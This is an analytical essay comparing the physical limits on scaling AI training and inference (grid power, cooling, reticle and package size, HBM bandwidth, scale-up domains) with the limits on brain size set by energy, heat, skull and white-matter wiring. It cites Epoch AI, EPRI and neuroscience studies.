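Electricity makes up only a small part of the price of a token, but training a large network takes a steady supply of it for months. A company that can afford the electricity may still have to wait years for a connection to the grid. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, which the company has to remove before it damages the chips. Animals have both problems, since a brain needs food and produces heat as it works.

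### The forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI asked whether the computation used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated how much power, how many chips and how much data one developer could obtain by then, and worked out the largest run that each would allow. It also looked at latency, because many training steps have to happen in order and each takes a minimum amount of time.

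| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run it allows, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's training run and 400 times that of Grok 4's. It thought power would probably be the tightest constraint, followed by chips, though the ranges overlap so much that the order could easily be different. The forecast covers only what is technically possible. A run of this size would require hundreds of billions of dollars, and the study mostly left aside whether anyone would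 spend that much.

To estimate how much power such a run would need, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts once cooling, networking and the rest of the server are included, so the whole cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but three things reduce the power it needs. Chips should become about four times as efficient by 2030, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers should double the arithmetic per watt, and a run that lasts three times as long can spread its energy use over more days. The estimate is therefore

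27 megawatts × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 gigawatts,

which the study gives as 6.

The power estimate depends heavily on the length of the run. Llama's training took 72 days, so a run three times as long would take about seven months. If competition kept runs at 72 days, the same calculation would give 17 gigawatts.

Epoch AI estimated how much power a training run spread across several sites could use, starting from the roughly 40 gigawatts of data-center capacity in the United States. At 15 percent growth a year, this capacity would reach about 90 gigawatts in 2030. Uses other than AI would need about 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of that and used 80 percent of its share for one run, the run could draw about 8 gigawatts. Because the 30 gigawatts is the difference between two larger forecasts, a small error in either would change it substantially. With growth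 of 12 percent instead of 15, only about 19 gigawatts would be left for AI and about 5 for the run.

### From power to parameters

A limit on power restricts a network's size less than it restricts the computation available for training. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, training a network with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N FLOP, or 120N². A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP could train a network of about 41 trillion parameters. Doubling the parameters takes four times the computation, so halving the power supply still allows a network about 70 percent as large.

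A network with 100 trillion parameters, one for each synapse in a typical estimate for the brain, would need 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP to train. On the assumptions behind the 6-gigawatt figure, that would take about 36 gigawatts, near the top of the range for several sites together. A developer could use much less power by training on fewer tokens per parameter, or by using a design that runs only a fraction of the parameters for each token. The forecast suggests that a conventional network of this size would need more power than any single site is likely to have by 2030, but it does not rule out a network as large as a brain by then, if parameters are at least roughly comparable to synapses.

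### Later forecasts

Forecasts from 2025 and 2026 mostly put the power for the largest run higher. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, published one with graphs by Epoch AI. In EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), the growth in power equals the growth in computation divided by the growth in the length of runs and in the efficiency of chips. With computation growing fourfold a year, runs getting 26 percent longer and chips 40 percent more efficient, power grows by

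4 / (1.26 × 1.4) ≈ 2.3 times a year.

EPRI expects the power needed for training runs to grow somewhat faster than it has so far, because runs already last about 100 days and cannot keep getting longer at the same rate. A run of more than 14 or 15 months would produce worse results than one started later with better chips and algorithms. At the expected rate, the power needed would rise from about 100 megawatts in early 2025 to 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

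Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extends the historical trend to about 10 gigawatts for the largest runs. A separate study of AI supercomputers projects 9 gigawatts for the largest machine. The agreement between these figures is weak evidence, because Epoch AI contributed to both and they extend much the same trend.

Expectations of total supply have risen further. The 2024 study estimated that 30 gigawatts would be available for AI in the United States in 2030. A year later, EPRI estimated that capacity was 5 gigawatts and could pass 50 by 2030. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an overview for Epoch AI, gives 100 gigawatts if the trend continues. If one training run could still use about 26 percent of the total, it would have 13 gigawatts by EPRI's figure and 26 by Ostrovsky's, both more than enough for a 10-gigawatt run.

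But the higher figures describe what AI companies would need if growth continued. EPRI did not model in detail whether the grid could deliver that much power, and it warns that doubling every year cannot last, because it means a thousandfold increase each decade. The 2024 study was deliberately cautious and assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts predicted. The later figures therefore show that companies want more power than the study allowed for, but not that they will get it.

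### The largest data centers

In January 2019, the AI supercomputer that needed the most power was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 13 megawatts. By 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 280 megawatts (Epoch AI, *AI Supercomputers*). The site that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, now has about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). xAI's Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

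These figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They leave out cooling. To estimate the peak power of a whole site, Epoch AI multiplies them by about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information. With those defaults, New Carlisle would need about 1,240 megawatts and Colossus 2 about 1,320, so Colossus 2 would be the larger site only when cooling is included.

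The growth rate of the largest sites also depends on whether one measures power or computation. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. This estimate rests on only ten data points, several from the same sites, and when the researchers varied the data within its likely errors, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. The record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Together, these rates imply that computation per watt rose by about 40 percent a year, the same rate EPRI found for leading AI chips.

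Growth at single sites may be about to slow. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to have much more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, after which it expected growth to return to the trend. Measured by power, the largest site under construction is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which should have 2,263 megawatts for computing in the second quarter of 2028. If the power of the largest site kept doubling every ten months from New Carlisle's present level, it would be about 3,600 megawatts by then. Companies can build a working site on empty land in under two years, so a site started soon could still reach that level in time.

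Even Fairwater would have only about 2.7 gigawatts including cooling, less than half of what the training run in the 2024 study would need. The largest power station in the United States can generate about 7 gigawatts, so no single US plant could supply a 10-gigawatt run. Ostrovsky expects companies to get around this by linking several data centers with optical fibre. According to EPRI, developers have already synchronised training between sites 15 to 50 miles apart, although distance adds delay and requires a lot of cable.

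### Waiting for the grid

Power stations are not the slowest part of the supply to build. Epoch AI gives these rough times for the United States:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Building a gas or solar plant | under 2 years |
| Delivery of a large transformer | up to 2 years |
| Waiting to connect a new plant to the grid | about 5 years |
| Building a transmission line | about 10 years |

A data center can therefore be ready years before the grid can serve it, so many companies generate power on site, usually from natural gas. When the local grid in Memphis could not supply the first Colossus, xAI brought in mobile turbine generators, and Ostrovsky reports that the company got a 140-megawatt data center running in 122 days. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods after the turbines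 arrived.

According to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), the largest proposed AI campuses would use several gigawatts, all from their own power plants, with no connection to the grid. A proposal costs far less than a power plant, so these plans show what companies hope to build and are weaker evidence of what they will build.

Sharing existing power stations can also cause disputes. Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its campus in Pennsylvania, and two utilities tried to limit the supply to 300 megawatts. They argued that Amazon would avoid paying its share of grid costs.

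Money is less of an obstacle. An H100 chip costs about $30,000, and Epoch AI calculated that building and running gas plants to power it would add at most about $6,000, or 20 percent, even with carbon capture. By 2030 it would add about 40 percent, because the price of computation halves every two years while the energy it uses halves only every three. If both trends held for another six years, the figure would double again to 80 percent, making electricity one of the main costs of a large network.

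Data centers could also use the grid when others do not need it. Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that if data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent, equal to about 22 hours of normal use, by partly shutting down at peak times, the grid could supply them with another 76 gigawatts. He adds that companies would already be doing this if it were easy, and training runs in particular need steady power.

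The limit on electricity is fairly similar to the limit on food, because both involve time. A foraging ape has only so many hours a day to find food, and an AI company has only so many years before its rivals release a better model. But a company that waits for a transmission line can build the larger network later, whereas an ape cannot get a larger brain by waiting. The company would also use a much smaller share of its supply. A brain uses 20 percent of the body's energy, while a 6-gigawatt run would use a little over 1 percent of the 477 gigawatts that the United States generated on average in 2023. All American AI data centers together would approach the brain's share only if they reached Ostrovsky's 100 gigawatts and ran at full power all year.

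Power supply therefore limits the largest runs in the next few years, but it looks like a trade-off rather than a hard limit. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* leaves open the possibility that runs beyond a few gigawatts will be too difficult to organise by 2030. That would delay larger networks, but it would not support Dettmers's claim that physics is about to stop them, because the physics of computing would not be the cause of the delay.

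### How blood cools the brain

If each gram of tissue uses the same energy, the heat a brain produces grows with its volume, which increases faster than its surface area. A brain twice as wide in every direction has eight times the volume but only four times the surface area. If heat could escape only through the surface, the middle of a large brain would get dangerously hot.

Blood solves most of this problem because it flows through the whole volume. Sandberg gives a flow of 750 to 1,000 millilitres a minute for a 20-watt brain and calls the cooling "relatively tight", since the blood arrives at body temperature. A millilitre of blood takes up about 3.8 joules for each degree it warms, so at that flow the blood warms by only 0.3 to 0.4 degrees as it passes through the brain.

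A brain of any size that gets enough blood to supply its oxygen also gets nearly enough to keep it cool. A millilitre of arterial blood carries about 0.2 millilitres of oxygen, and cells release about 20 joules for each millilitre of oxygen they use. Even if the brain took all the oxygen, the blood would gain about 4 joules per millilitre and warm by about one degree. The heart would, however, have to supply a larger brain with more blood. At rest it pumps about 5 litres a minute, and a brain twice as large as ours would take 1.5 to 2 litres of that.

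The neuroscientist Jan Karbowski modelled the brain's heat balance in *Thermodynamic constraints on neural dimensions, firing rates, brain temperature and size* (2009). Thin nerve fibres have more membrane for their volume, so their ion pumps produce more heat in a given space. In his model, fibres below a certain thickness would overheat the brain, but the average fibre in mammals is at least ten times thicker than this.

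Elephants and sperm whales also cool brains several times heavier than ours, although their brain tissue probably uses less energy per gram. Heat may still matter when the whole body is hot, as in a fever or a long run, because warmer blood cools the brain less. Sandberg is right that the brain's temperature has little room to rise, but the evidence that heat stopped the human brain from growing larger is weak.

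### Dennard scaling and dark silicon

Chips did run into a heat limit, in about 2005. Before that, engineers could shrink transistors without making chips hotter. The power a transistor uses for switching is roughly

C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is how many times it switches each second. In 1974, Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described how all three should change as transistors shrink. If a transistor becomes 0.7 times as wide, C and V both fall to 0.7 of their old values and f can rise 1.4-fold. Each transistor then uses about half as much power. Twice as many fit into the same area, so the area produces the same heat as before while doing far more work.

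This pattern, called Dennard scaling, ended when engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. A transistor that switches on at a very low voltage also leaks current when it should be off, and this leakage had become a serious waste of power. If the voltage stays the same while C and f change as before, each transistor uses as much power as its larger predecessor, and the heat per square centimetre doubles with each generation. To avoid this, manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds. Even so, the heat per square centimetre rises about 1.4-fold with each generation if every transistor is in use.

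After two such generations, a chip would produce twice as much heat as its cooling could remove, so about half of it would have to stay off at any moment. Engineers call the inactive part "dark silicon". In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (2011), Hadi Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues forecast that designers would have to switch off 21 percent of a chip at the 22-nanometre generation, then a year away, and more than half at 8 nanometres. They expected ordinary parallel programs to run only 7.9 times faster by 2024, whereas doubling in speed with each of the five generations would have made them 32 times faster.

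Chip designers found several ways to use transistors that they could not run at full speed. They gave more of the chip to memory, which produces little heat because most of it sits idle at any moment. They built GPUs with thousands of slower arithmetic units instead of a few fast ones. They also added circuits that do only matrix multiplication, and these do much more arithmetic per joule than a general-purpose processor. The 2011 forecast was about general-purpose processors. Neural networks avoided much of the problem because nearly all their work is matrix multiplication, which specialised circuits do well.

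Designers also let chips use more power and improved the cooling. Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100, draws 1,000 watts instead of 700. According to EPRI, it performs 127 percent more operations a second, so it is roughly 60 percent more efficient.

Dark silicon resembles the brain's sparse activity, in which only a small share of neurons are strongly active at once, but the causes differ. In Lennie's calculation, the brain is limited by its energy supply, while a chip with dark silicon has plenty of energy but cannot get rid of the heat.

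The end of Dennard scaling is a useful precedent for Dettmers, since it shows that a dependable source of cheaper computing can run out within a few years. Epoch AI acknowledges that improvement in AI chips could slow in a similar way, but it saw no sign of this in 2025 and cites a theoretical analysis that leaves room for at least a further 50-fold improvement. If chip efficiency kept improving at the 26 to 40 percent a year that EPRI reports, a 50-fold gain would take 12 to 17 years. The precedent also partly weakens Dettmers's case, because designers found other ways to improve performance after 2005.

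### Watts per litre and watts per square centimetre

A 20-watt brain with a volume of 1.3 litres produces about 15 watts per litre. Volume is the natural measure because brain cells produce heat and blood vessels remove it throughout the tissue.

A chip makes its heat in a very thin layer of transistors, and most of it leaves through one flat face. Engineers therefore measure it by area. The H100's processor covers about 8.1 square centimetres, so 700 watts comes to

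700 / 8.1 ≈ 86 watts per square centimetre.

This figure is a little high, because some of the 700 watts goes to the memory beside the processor. A 2,000-watt kitchen hotplate 20 centimetres across produces about 6 watts per square centimetre. The B200 uses more power than the H100, at 1,000 watts, but spreads it over a larger area. Its two pieces of silicon total about 16 square centimetres, which gives roughly 60 watts per square centimetre.

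A watts-per-litre figure for the H100 is misleading. The silicon is less than a millimetre thick, so a litre of it would produce over a million watts, but nobody could build that litre because the heat from the inner layers would have to pass through all the outer ones. A stack of ten working processors would push about 860 watts through each square centimetre of its top face. For this reason, Dettmers argued, silicon as dense in computing power as the brain would overheat. Engineers are working on channels that would carry liquid between the layers, as blood vessels do in a brain.

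Whole racks make a fairer comparison because they include the space for cooling. In a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the chips alone draw 72 kilowatts, at 1,000 watts each. EPRI estimates that the other equipment in a server roughly doubles the power, which would bring the rack to 144 kilowatts, but the usual rating is about 120. At that rating, a rack of about 1.5 cubic metres produces 80 watts of heat per litre, around five times as much as a brain.

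### How liquid cooling works

Fans cannot easily cool a rack like this. A litre of air absorbs about 1.2 joules for each degree it warms. If the air warmed by 10 degrees as it passed through the rack, removing 120 kilowatts of heat would take 10,000 litres of air a second, a wind of about 27 kilometres an hour through the whole front of the rack. A litre of water absorbs about 4,200 joules per degree, so less than 3 litres a second would remove the same heat with the same rise in temperature.

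In a modern data center, pumps push a liquid coolant through metal plates attached to the chips. The warm coolant leaves the rack and passes its heat to a separate stream of water, which releases the heat outdoors, as Ostrovsky describes. The two liquids never mix, so dirt from the outdoor equipment does not reach the narrow channels on the chips.

The arrangement resembles the brain's circulation, in which blood collects heat and releases it at the skin and lungs. But chips work at temperatures that would kill a neuron, so their coolant can warm much more on each pass. For each watt, the brain needs about 30 times as much blood as the rack needs water.

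Ostrovsky says that less than half of the power in an AI data center reaches the chips, and that a significant share of the rest goes to cooling. Epoch AI's figure of 1,700 watts for each 700-watt H100 also puts the chips' share below half. But most of the extra 1,000 watts goes to equipment inside the servers, including processors, network links and fans. EPRI estimates that cooling and other needs outside the servers add only 10 to 30 percent to what the servers use. Eliminating the power used for cooling would therefore free less than a quarter of a site's power for computing.

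### Spreading the chips out

A company can install twice as many racks and twice as much cooling to double a network's hardware without making any chip hotter. Heat limits how much computing fits into a given space, but not the total amount of computing, as long as the site can release the heat outdoors.

The drawback of spreading equipment out is that signals have to travel farther. Suppose a site has 1,000 megawatts of computing equipment and each rack, with its share of the aisle, takes up three square metres. At 120 kilowatts a rack, the site needs about 8,300 racks, which fit into a square about 160 metres across. If weaker cooling limited each rack to 20 kilowatts, the site would need 50,000 racks and a square almost 390 metres across. Cables between distant racks would be about 2.4 times as long, so signals would take about 2.4 times as long to cross the site.

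Better cooling makes a large network faster by letting engineers place its chips closer together. Proximity matters most for chips that exchange data constantly, which is why Nvidia packs 72 of them into one rack despite the heat. Chips that exchange data less often can be in another building, or in another state if power is available there. An animal cannot spread its brain out this way, because all of it has to travel with the body.

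## Skull, birth canal and the size of a chip

A brain is one connected organ that begins to grow in the womb, passes through the birth canal when it is already large, and finishes growing inside a single skull. The part of a machine most like this is the chip, because a factory makes each chip as a single piece of silicon and the factory's equipment limits its size. This analogy does not seem to be common. Dettmers writes about pregnancy and chips in the same essay but never compares the birth canal with the size of a chip.

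### The largest single chip

Chip factories print circuits with light. A machine called a scanner projects a pattern from a plate (the mask, or reticle) onto a disc of silicon (the wafer). According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Are Larger Reticle Sizes On The Horizon?*, masks are 6 inches square and scanners shrink the pattern fourfold. The largest area a scanner can print at once is 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. The scanner then moves the wafer and prints the next area. Processors from Nvidia and Google already cover about 800 square millimetres (The Next Web's *TSMC backs ASML's plan for bigger masks*), so they have almost no room to grow as single chips.

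The next generation of scanners, called "High-NA", will print finer details, but light strikes the mask at an angle where the incoming and outgoing beams could interfere. To prevent this, the optics shrink the pattern eightfold in one direction, which halves the area they can print at once to 429 square millimetres. To make a bigger chip, a factory has to print it in two parts and stitch them together. If the two masks are out of line by 2 nanometres, the features at the join are at least 10 percent off their intended size. But in one study, keeping wires and circuits away from the join reduced the loss of performance to about 0.2 percent.

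The scanner maker ASML and the chip maker TSMC plan to replace the 6-inch masks with 12-inch ones. They hope to have a pilot line by 2031 and be ready for production by 2033 (ASML (2026)). Even then, the largest High-NA chips would only return to about 800 square millimetres, according to Braun's *Larger Masks Are Expected to Pave the Way for High-NA EUV*. The limit on chip size comes partly from optics and partly from an old mask standard, which is expensive to change because 14 kinds of equipment depend on it.

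### Packages and whole wafers

Designers get around the limit by joining several chips, or dies, in one package. The dies sit side by side on an interposer, a base layer with very fine wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell combines two large processor dies with eight stacks of memory. Early on, TSMC and Broadcom planned an interposer of 1,700 square millimetres, twice the area a scanner can print at once (AnandTech's *TSMC & Broadcom Develop 1,700 mm2 CoWoS Interposer*). According to *chips getting bigger and bigger*, TSMC now plans packages 14 times the scanner's limit for 2028, with about 10 large processor dies and 20 memory stacks.

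The company Cerebras instead keeps almost the whole wafer as one chip. The largest square that fits on a 300-millimetre wafer covers about 45,000 square millimetres, 52 times the usual limit. An early Cerebras chip had 1.2 trillion transistors, and its designers hoped to keep a network's parameters in SRAM, a fast memory on the processor itself. SRAM normally needs six transistors per bit, so even if every transistor had been used for memory, the chip would have held only 25 gigabytes. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that language models soon outgrew such designs, and that Cerebras and another company, Groq, had to add external memory. Ma and Patterson work for Google, which makes competing chips, but the transistor count supports their point.

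Defects are another reason to keep dies small. If a wafer has D defects per square centimetre, scattered at random, the share of dies of area A without any defect is

e^(−AD).

Suppose D is 0.1. About 42 percent of dies at the 858-square-millimetre limit would be flawless, compared with 65 percent of dies half that size. Each square centimetre of flawless silicon would cost about one and a half times as much in the larger dies. A wafer-sized chip would have about 45 defects, so it can work only if its designers include spare circuits to replace the faulty ones. Makers of ordinary chips also sell imperfect ones with the faulty parts switched off.

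Smaller dies have drawbacks too. SemiAnalysis' *Die Size And Reticle Conundrum* describes replacing a die of 25 by 32 millimetres with two of 13.5 by 32. This takes 8 percent more silicon and 1.875 times as many exposures, because two of the smaller dies are 27 millimetres wide together and the scanner can print only 26 at once.

Packaging capacity is also scarce. In July 2026, TSMC's head, C.C. Wei, said capacity for CoWoS, its method of joining processors and memory, was "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* says Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as the previous generation. TSMC has not confirmed the price increase. Industry estimates put its packaging capacity at 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000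 in 2027. If TSMC gets near that target, the shortage will have delayed larger packages but not limited them permanently.

### Memory capacity and bandwidth

Engineers can split a network across several accelerators, so a chip's area matters less than how much memory they can attach to it and how fast the chip can read that memory. Accelerators keep parameters in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor.

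Consider a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, 49 billion of which are active for each token. At one byte per parameter, it fills 1,050 gigabytes. Nvidia's newest accelerator, Rubin, has 288 gigabytes of memory and reads 19.2 terabytes a second, according to Nvidia. The model therefore needs

1,050 / 288 ≈ 3.6,

or four accelerators in practice. Reading the active parameters for one token takes a single Rubin

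49 gigabytes / 19,200 gigabytes per second ≈ 2.6 milliseconds.

The table also includes the H100, which reads 3.35 terabytes a second from memory, and AMD's MI455X. The MI455X's specifications come from Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*.

| Accelerator | Memory | Number needed to hold the model | Time for one to read 49 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
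| H100 | 80 gigabytes | 14 | 15 milliseconds |
| Rubin | 288 gigabytes | 4 | 2.6 milliseconds |
| MI455X | 432 gigabytes | 3 | 2.1 milliseconds |

At Rubin's speed, one user could get at most about 390 tokens a second. If four Rubins divided the reading equally, it would take 0.64 milliseconds, plus the time they need to exchange results. A Rubin can perform 17.5 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so the 98 billion operations for one token take 5.6 microseconds, about 450 times less than the reading takes on one Rubin. Batching narrows this gap because many users share each reading. A brain has no such gap, because a synapse stores its strength where it affects the signal.

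The model in the example needs 21 times as much memory as it reads for each token. All the parameters of such a model have to stay in memory because different tokens use different ones (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*). Memory use also depends on numerical precision. A model with 671 billion parameters fills 1.34 terabytes at two bytes per parameter (*DAK*, 2026), more than the larger model in the example fills at one byte per parameter.

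A network with 100 trillion parameters, one for each synapse, would need 348 Rubins at one byte per parameter. But a synapse may store much less than a byte of useful information. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) estimates that everything a brain has learned amounts to at most about 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes. On that estimate, one Rubin could hold the learned contents of 23 brains. The essay describes its numbers as rough, and nobody has built a network that small with all of a person's abilities. The memory a machine would need to match a brain is therefore uncertain by a factor of thousands.

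### The memory wall

For decades, arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory speed, a widening gap that engineers call the memory wall. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 20 years, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware grew 3-fold every two years, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over the 20 years, that amounts to about 59,000-fold for arithmetic, 110-fold for memory and 29-fold for links.

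Ma and Patterson give a smaller gap for Nvidia's GPUs, whose arithmetic speed grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while their memory bandwidth grew 17-fold. The 80-fold figure is for 64-bit arithmetic, though, and neural networks have also gained speed by using shorter numbers. Shorter numbers help with memory too, since a chip can read twice as many parameters a second when each is stored in 8 bits instead of 16.

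HBM's price per gigabyte also rose 35 percent between 2023 and 2025, partly because stacks with more layers are harder to make. The price of ordinary memory fell by about half between 2022 and 2025, before a surge in demand raised all memory prices in 2026. In September 2026, Nvidia cut Rubin's published memory bandwidth from 22 terabytes a second to 19.2 but kept its headline figure for arithmetic the same (TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*).

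These trends support Dettmers's claim that moving data is harder to improve than arithmetic. They give less support to his claim that GPUs have stopped improving, since Rubin reads memory about six times as fast as the H100 did four years earlier. That comparison leaves out price, so it does not refute his argument about performance per dollar.

Memory capacity is easier to add than bandwidth. *DAK* describes an Nvidia system in which the GPU can also use the ordinary memory of a neighbouring processor. This increases the GPU's memory capacity by 500 percent but its bandwidth by only 12.5 percent. Ma and Patterson favour stacks of flash memory, the kind that phones use for storage. A flash stack could hold 512 gigabytes, compared with 48 for a stack of HBM with the same reading speed, so eight flash stacks could hold about four trillion one-byte parameters beside one processor. Flash wears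 out if a computer writes to it too often, and it takes longer than HBM to begin each read. It would therefore suit parameters, which stay fixed during inference, better than users' constantly changing contexts. If flash works, networks that use only a few of their parameters at a time could become much larger without needing much more bandwidth.

### The scale-up domain

A large network has to run on several accelerators, so a better counterpart to the skull may be the scale-up domain, the group of accelerators with links fast enough for all of them to work closely together. In Nvidia's current Vera Rubin rack, this domain has 72 GPUs, with 20.7 terabytes of memory and 1,400 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth in total. Each GPU has 3 terabytes a second of bandwidth to the others in the rack, but only 0.45 terabytes a second to the network outside. AMD's competing Helios rack has 31 terabytes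 of memory.

The Vera Rubin rack could hold about 20 trillion parameters at one byte each, with almost no room for anything else. A network of 100 trillion parameters would fill almost five racks. A company can run a network across several racks, but the accelerators exchange small messages many times for each token, and these exchanges take longer over the slower links between racks.

The size of the domain also affects the price of running a model. *TileLens* (2026) notes that memory capacity limits the saving from batching, because users' contexts also take up memory. Patel and Singh calculate that one user's context of 128,000 tokens takes up 42.9 gigabytes with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table compares Nvidia's eight-GPU Rubin system, which has 2 terabytes of memory, with the 72-GPU rack, assuming that larger models need the same amount of memory per context.

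| Model size | Users on 8 GPUs | Users per GPU | Users on 72 GPUs | Users per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 trillion parameters | 22 | 2.8 | 458 | 6.4 |
| 1.9 trillion parameters | 2 | 0.25 | 438 | 6.1 |

The larger model leaves so little memory free on eight GPUs that the hardware cost per user rises 11-fold, compared with less than 5 percent on the rack. The calculation covers only memory and leaves out the fact that serving more users at once slows each person's answers. Still, a company with only eight-GPU systems would have a strong reason to keep its model to about a trillion parameters, while one with racks could nearly double that size at little extra cost per user.

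Large domains are cheap only if enough people use them. Dettmers says this gives leading laboratories an advantage, since they have the customers to keep them busy. He thinks better software could let smaller companies run a model of about 300 billion parameters just as efficiently.

### Assembly and copying

A Vera Rubin rack contains 1,296 Nvidia and memory chips. Factories make these chips separately and can reject faulty ones before anyone assembles the rack. A human brain has to pass through the birth canal whole, but it does most of its growing afterwards, which is somewhat like assembling a rack after its chips have left the factory. That growth has to take place inside one skull while the brain keeps working, whereas engineers can switch off a machine, replace its chips or connect another rack.

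The trained network is also separate from the hardware, so a company can copy the trained 1.05-trillion-parameter model to another rack in 21 seconds over a link that carries 50 gigabytes a second. Every human brain has to grow and learn for itself. But copying only produces more networks of the same size, and to get a larger one, a company still has to connect enough accelerators to train it.

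## Wiring, bandwidth and delay

A brain's grey matter contains the bodies of its neurons, their synapses and their short local connections. Its white matter consists of long axons that connect distant areas. Many of these axons are coated in myelin, a pale fatty insulation that speeds up signals. In mammals, this long-distance wiring takes up a larger share of the volume of larger brains. Engineers who train a network on thousands of chips have a related problem, because the chips must exchange more data as their number grows.

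### White matter and grey matter

The best-known measurement comes from Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*. They compared mammals from the pygmy shrew to the elephant and found that the volume of white matter, W, rises with the volume of grey matter, G, roughly as

W ∝ G^1.23.

A brain with ten times as much grey matter therefore has about 17 times as much white matter.

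The blog post *paper a day* (2006) summarises their explanation, which assumes that every square centimetre of cortex has long axons with the same total cross-section, and that the shape of the cortex keeps those axons as short as possible. The cortex gets thicker in larger animals, roughly as G^0.10, so its area grows only as G^0.90. The length of the axons grows in proportion to the brain's width, G^(1/3). White matter therefore grows as G^(0.90 + 0.33) = G^1.23, which matches the measurement. If the cortex always had the same thickness, its area would grow in proportion to G, and white matter would grow as G^(4/3).

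The match is consistent with brains having short wiring, but it doesn't show that evolution minimised it. Other measurements give different exponents. *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex* (Bush and Allman, 2003) reports 1.28 for the neocortex of 45 species, but only 1.13 for the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* gives 1.18 among monkeys and apes. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* reports that rodents and primates follow separate curves, and *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* disputes that any universal law exists. For the neocortex, these exponents still mean that ten times as much grey matter comes with 15 to 19 times as much white matter.

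Even with this extra wiring, a larger brain is less well connected than a small one. If each neuron connected to a fixed share of the others, a brain with 100 times as many neurons would need 10,000 times as many connections. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Scientific American that neuron size cannot increase enough from a mouse's brain to a cow's to support this. Larger brains instead have closely connected groups of neurons, with few long connections between the groups.

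### Axon width and delay

A myelinated axon carries signals at a speed roughly proportional to its diameter (*Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*), but its volume grows with the square of the diameter. If a brain doubled in length, width and height, its long axons would be twice as long and would have to be twice as thick to deliver signals in the same time, so each would take up eight times as much space. The brain's volume would also be eight times as large, so it would have room for no more long axons than before, although it might have eight times as many neurons to connect.

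Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, turned this trade-off into an estimate. In the simplest version of their model, each of N neurons has one long myelinated axon, and these axons fill the brain. The average delay is then about

√N / B,

where B is the speed an axon gains per unit of diameter, about 5 metres per second for each micrometre. The diameter itself drops out of the formula, because thicker axons are faster but also make the brain proportionally wider. With 10 billion neurons, their figure for the human neocortex, the delay is about 20 milliseconds. A mouse's 10 million neurons give 0.6 milliseconds. These estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, but in this model a brain with four times as many neurons has twice the delay however thick its axons are.

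They also calculated that if any neuron in a human cortex could connect to any other, signals would take seconds to arrive. If signals had to arrive within about a millisecond, only some 10,000 neurons could be connected this way, about as many as in a cortical column, a small cylinder of tissue.

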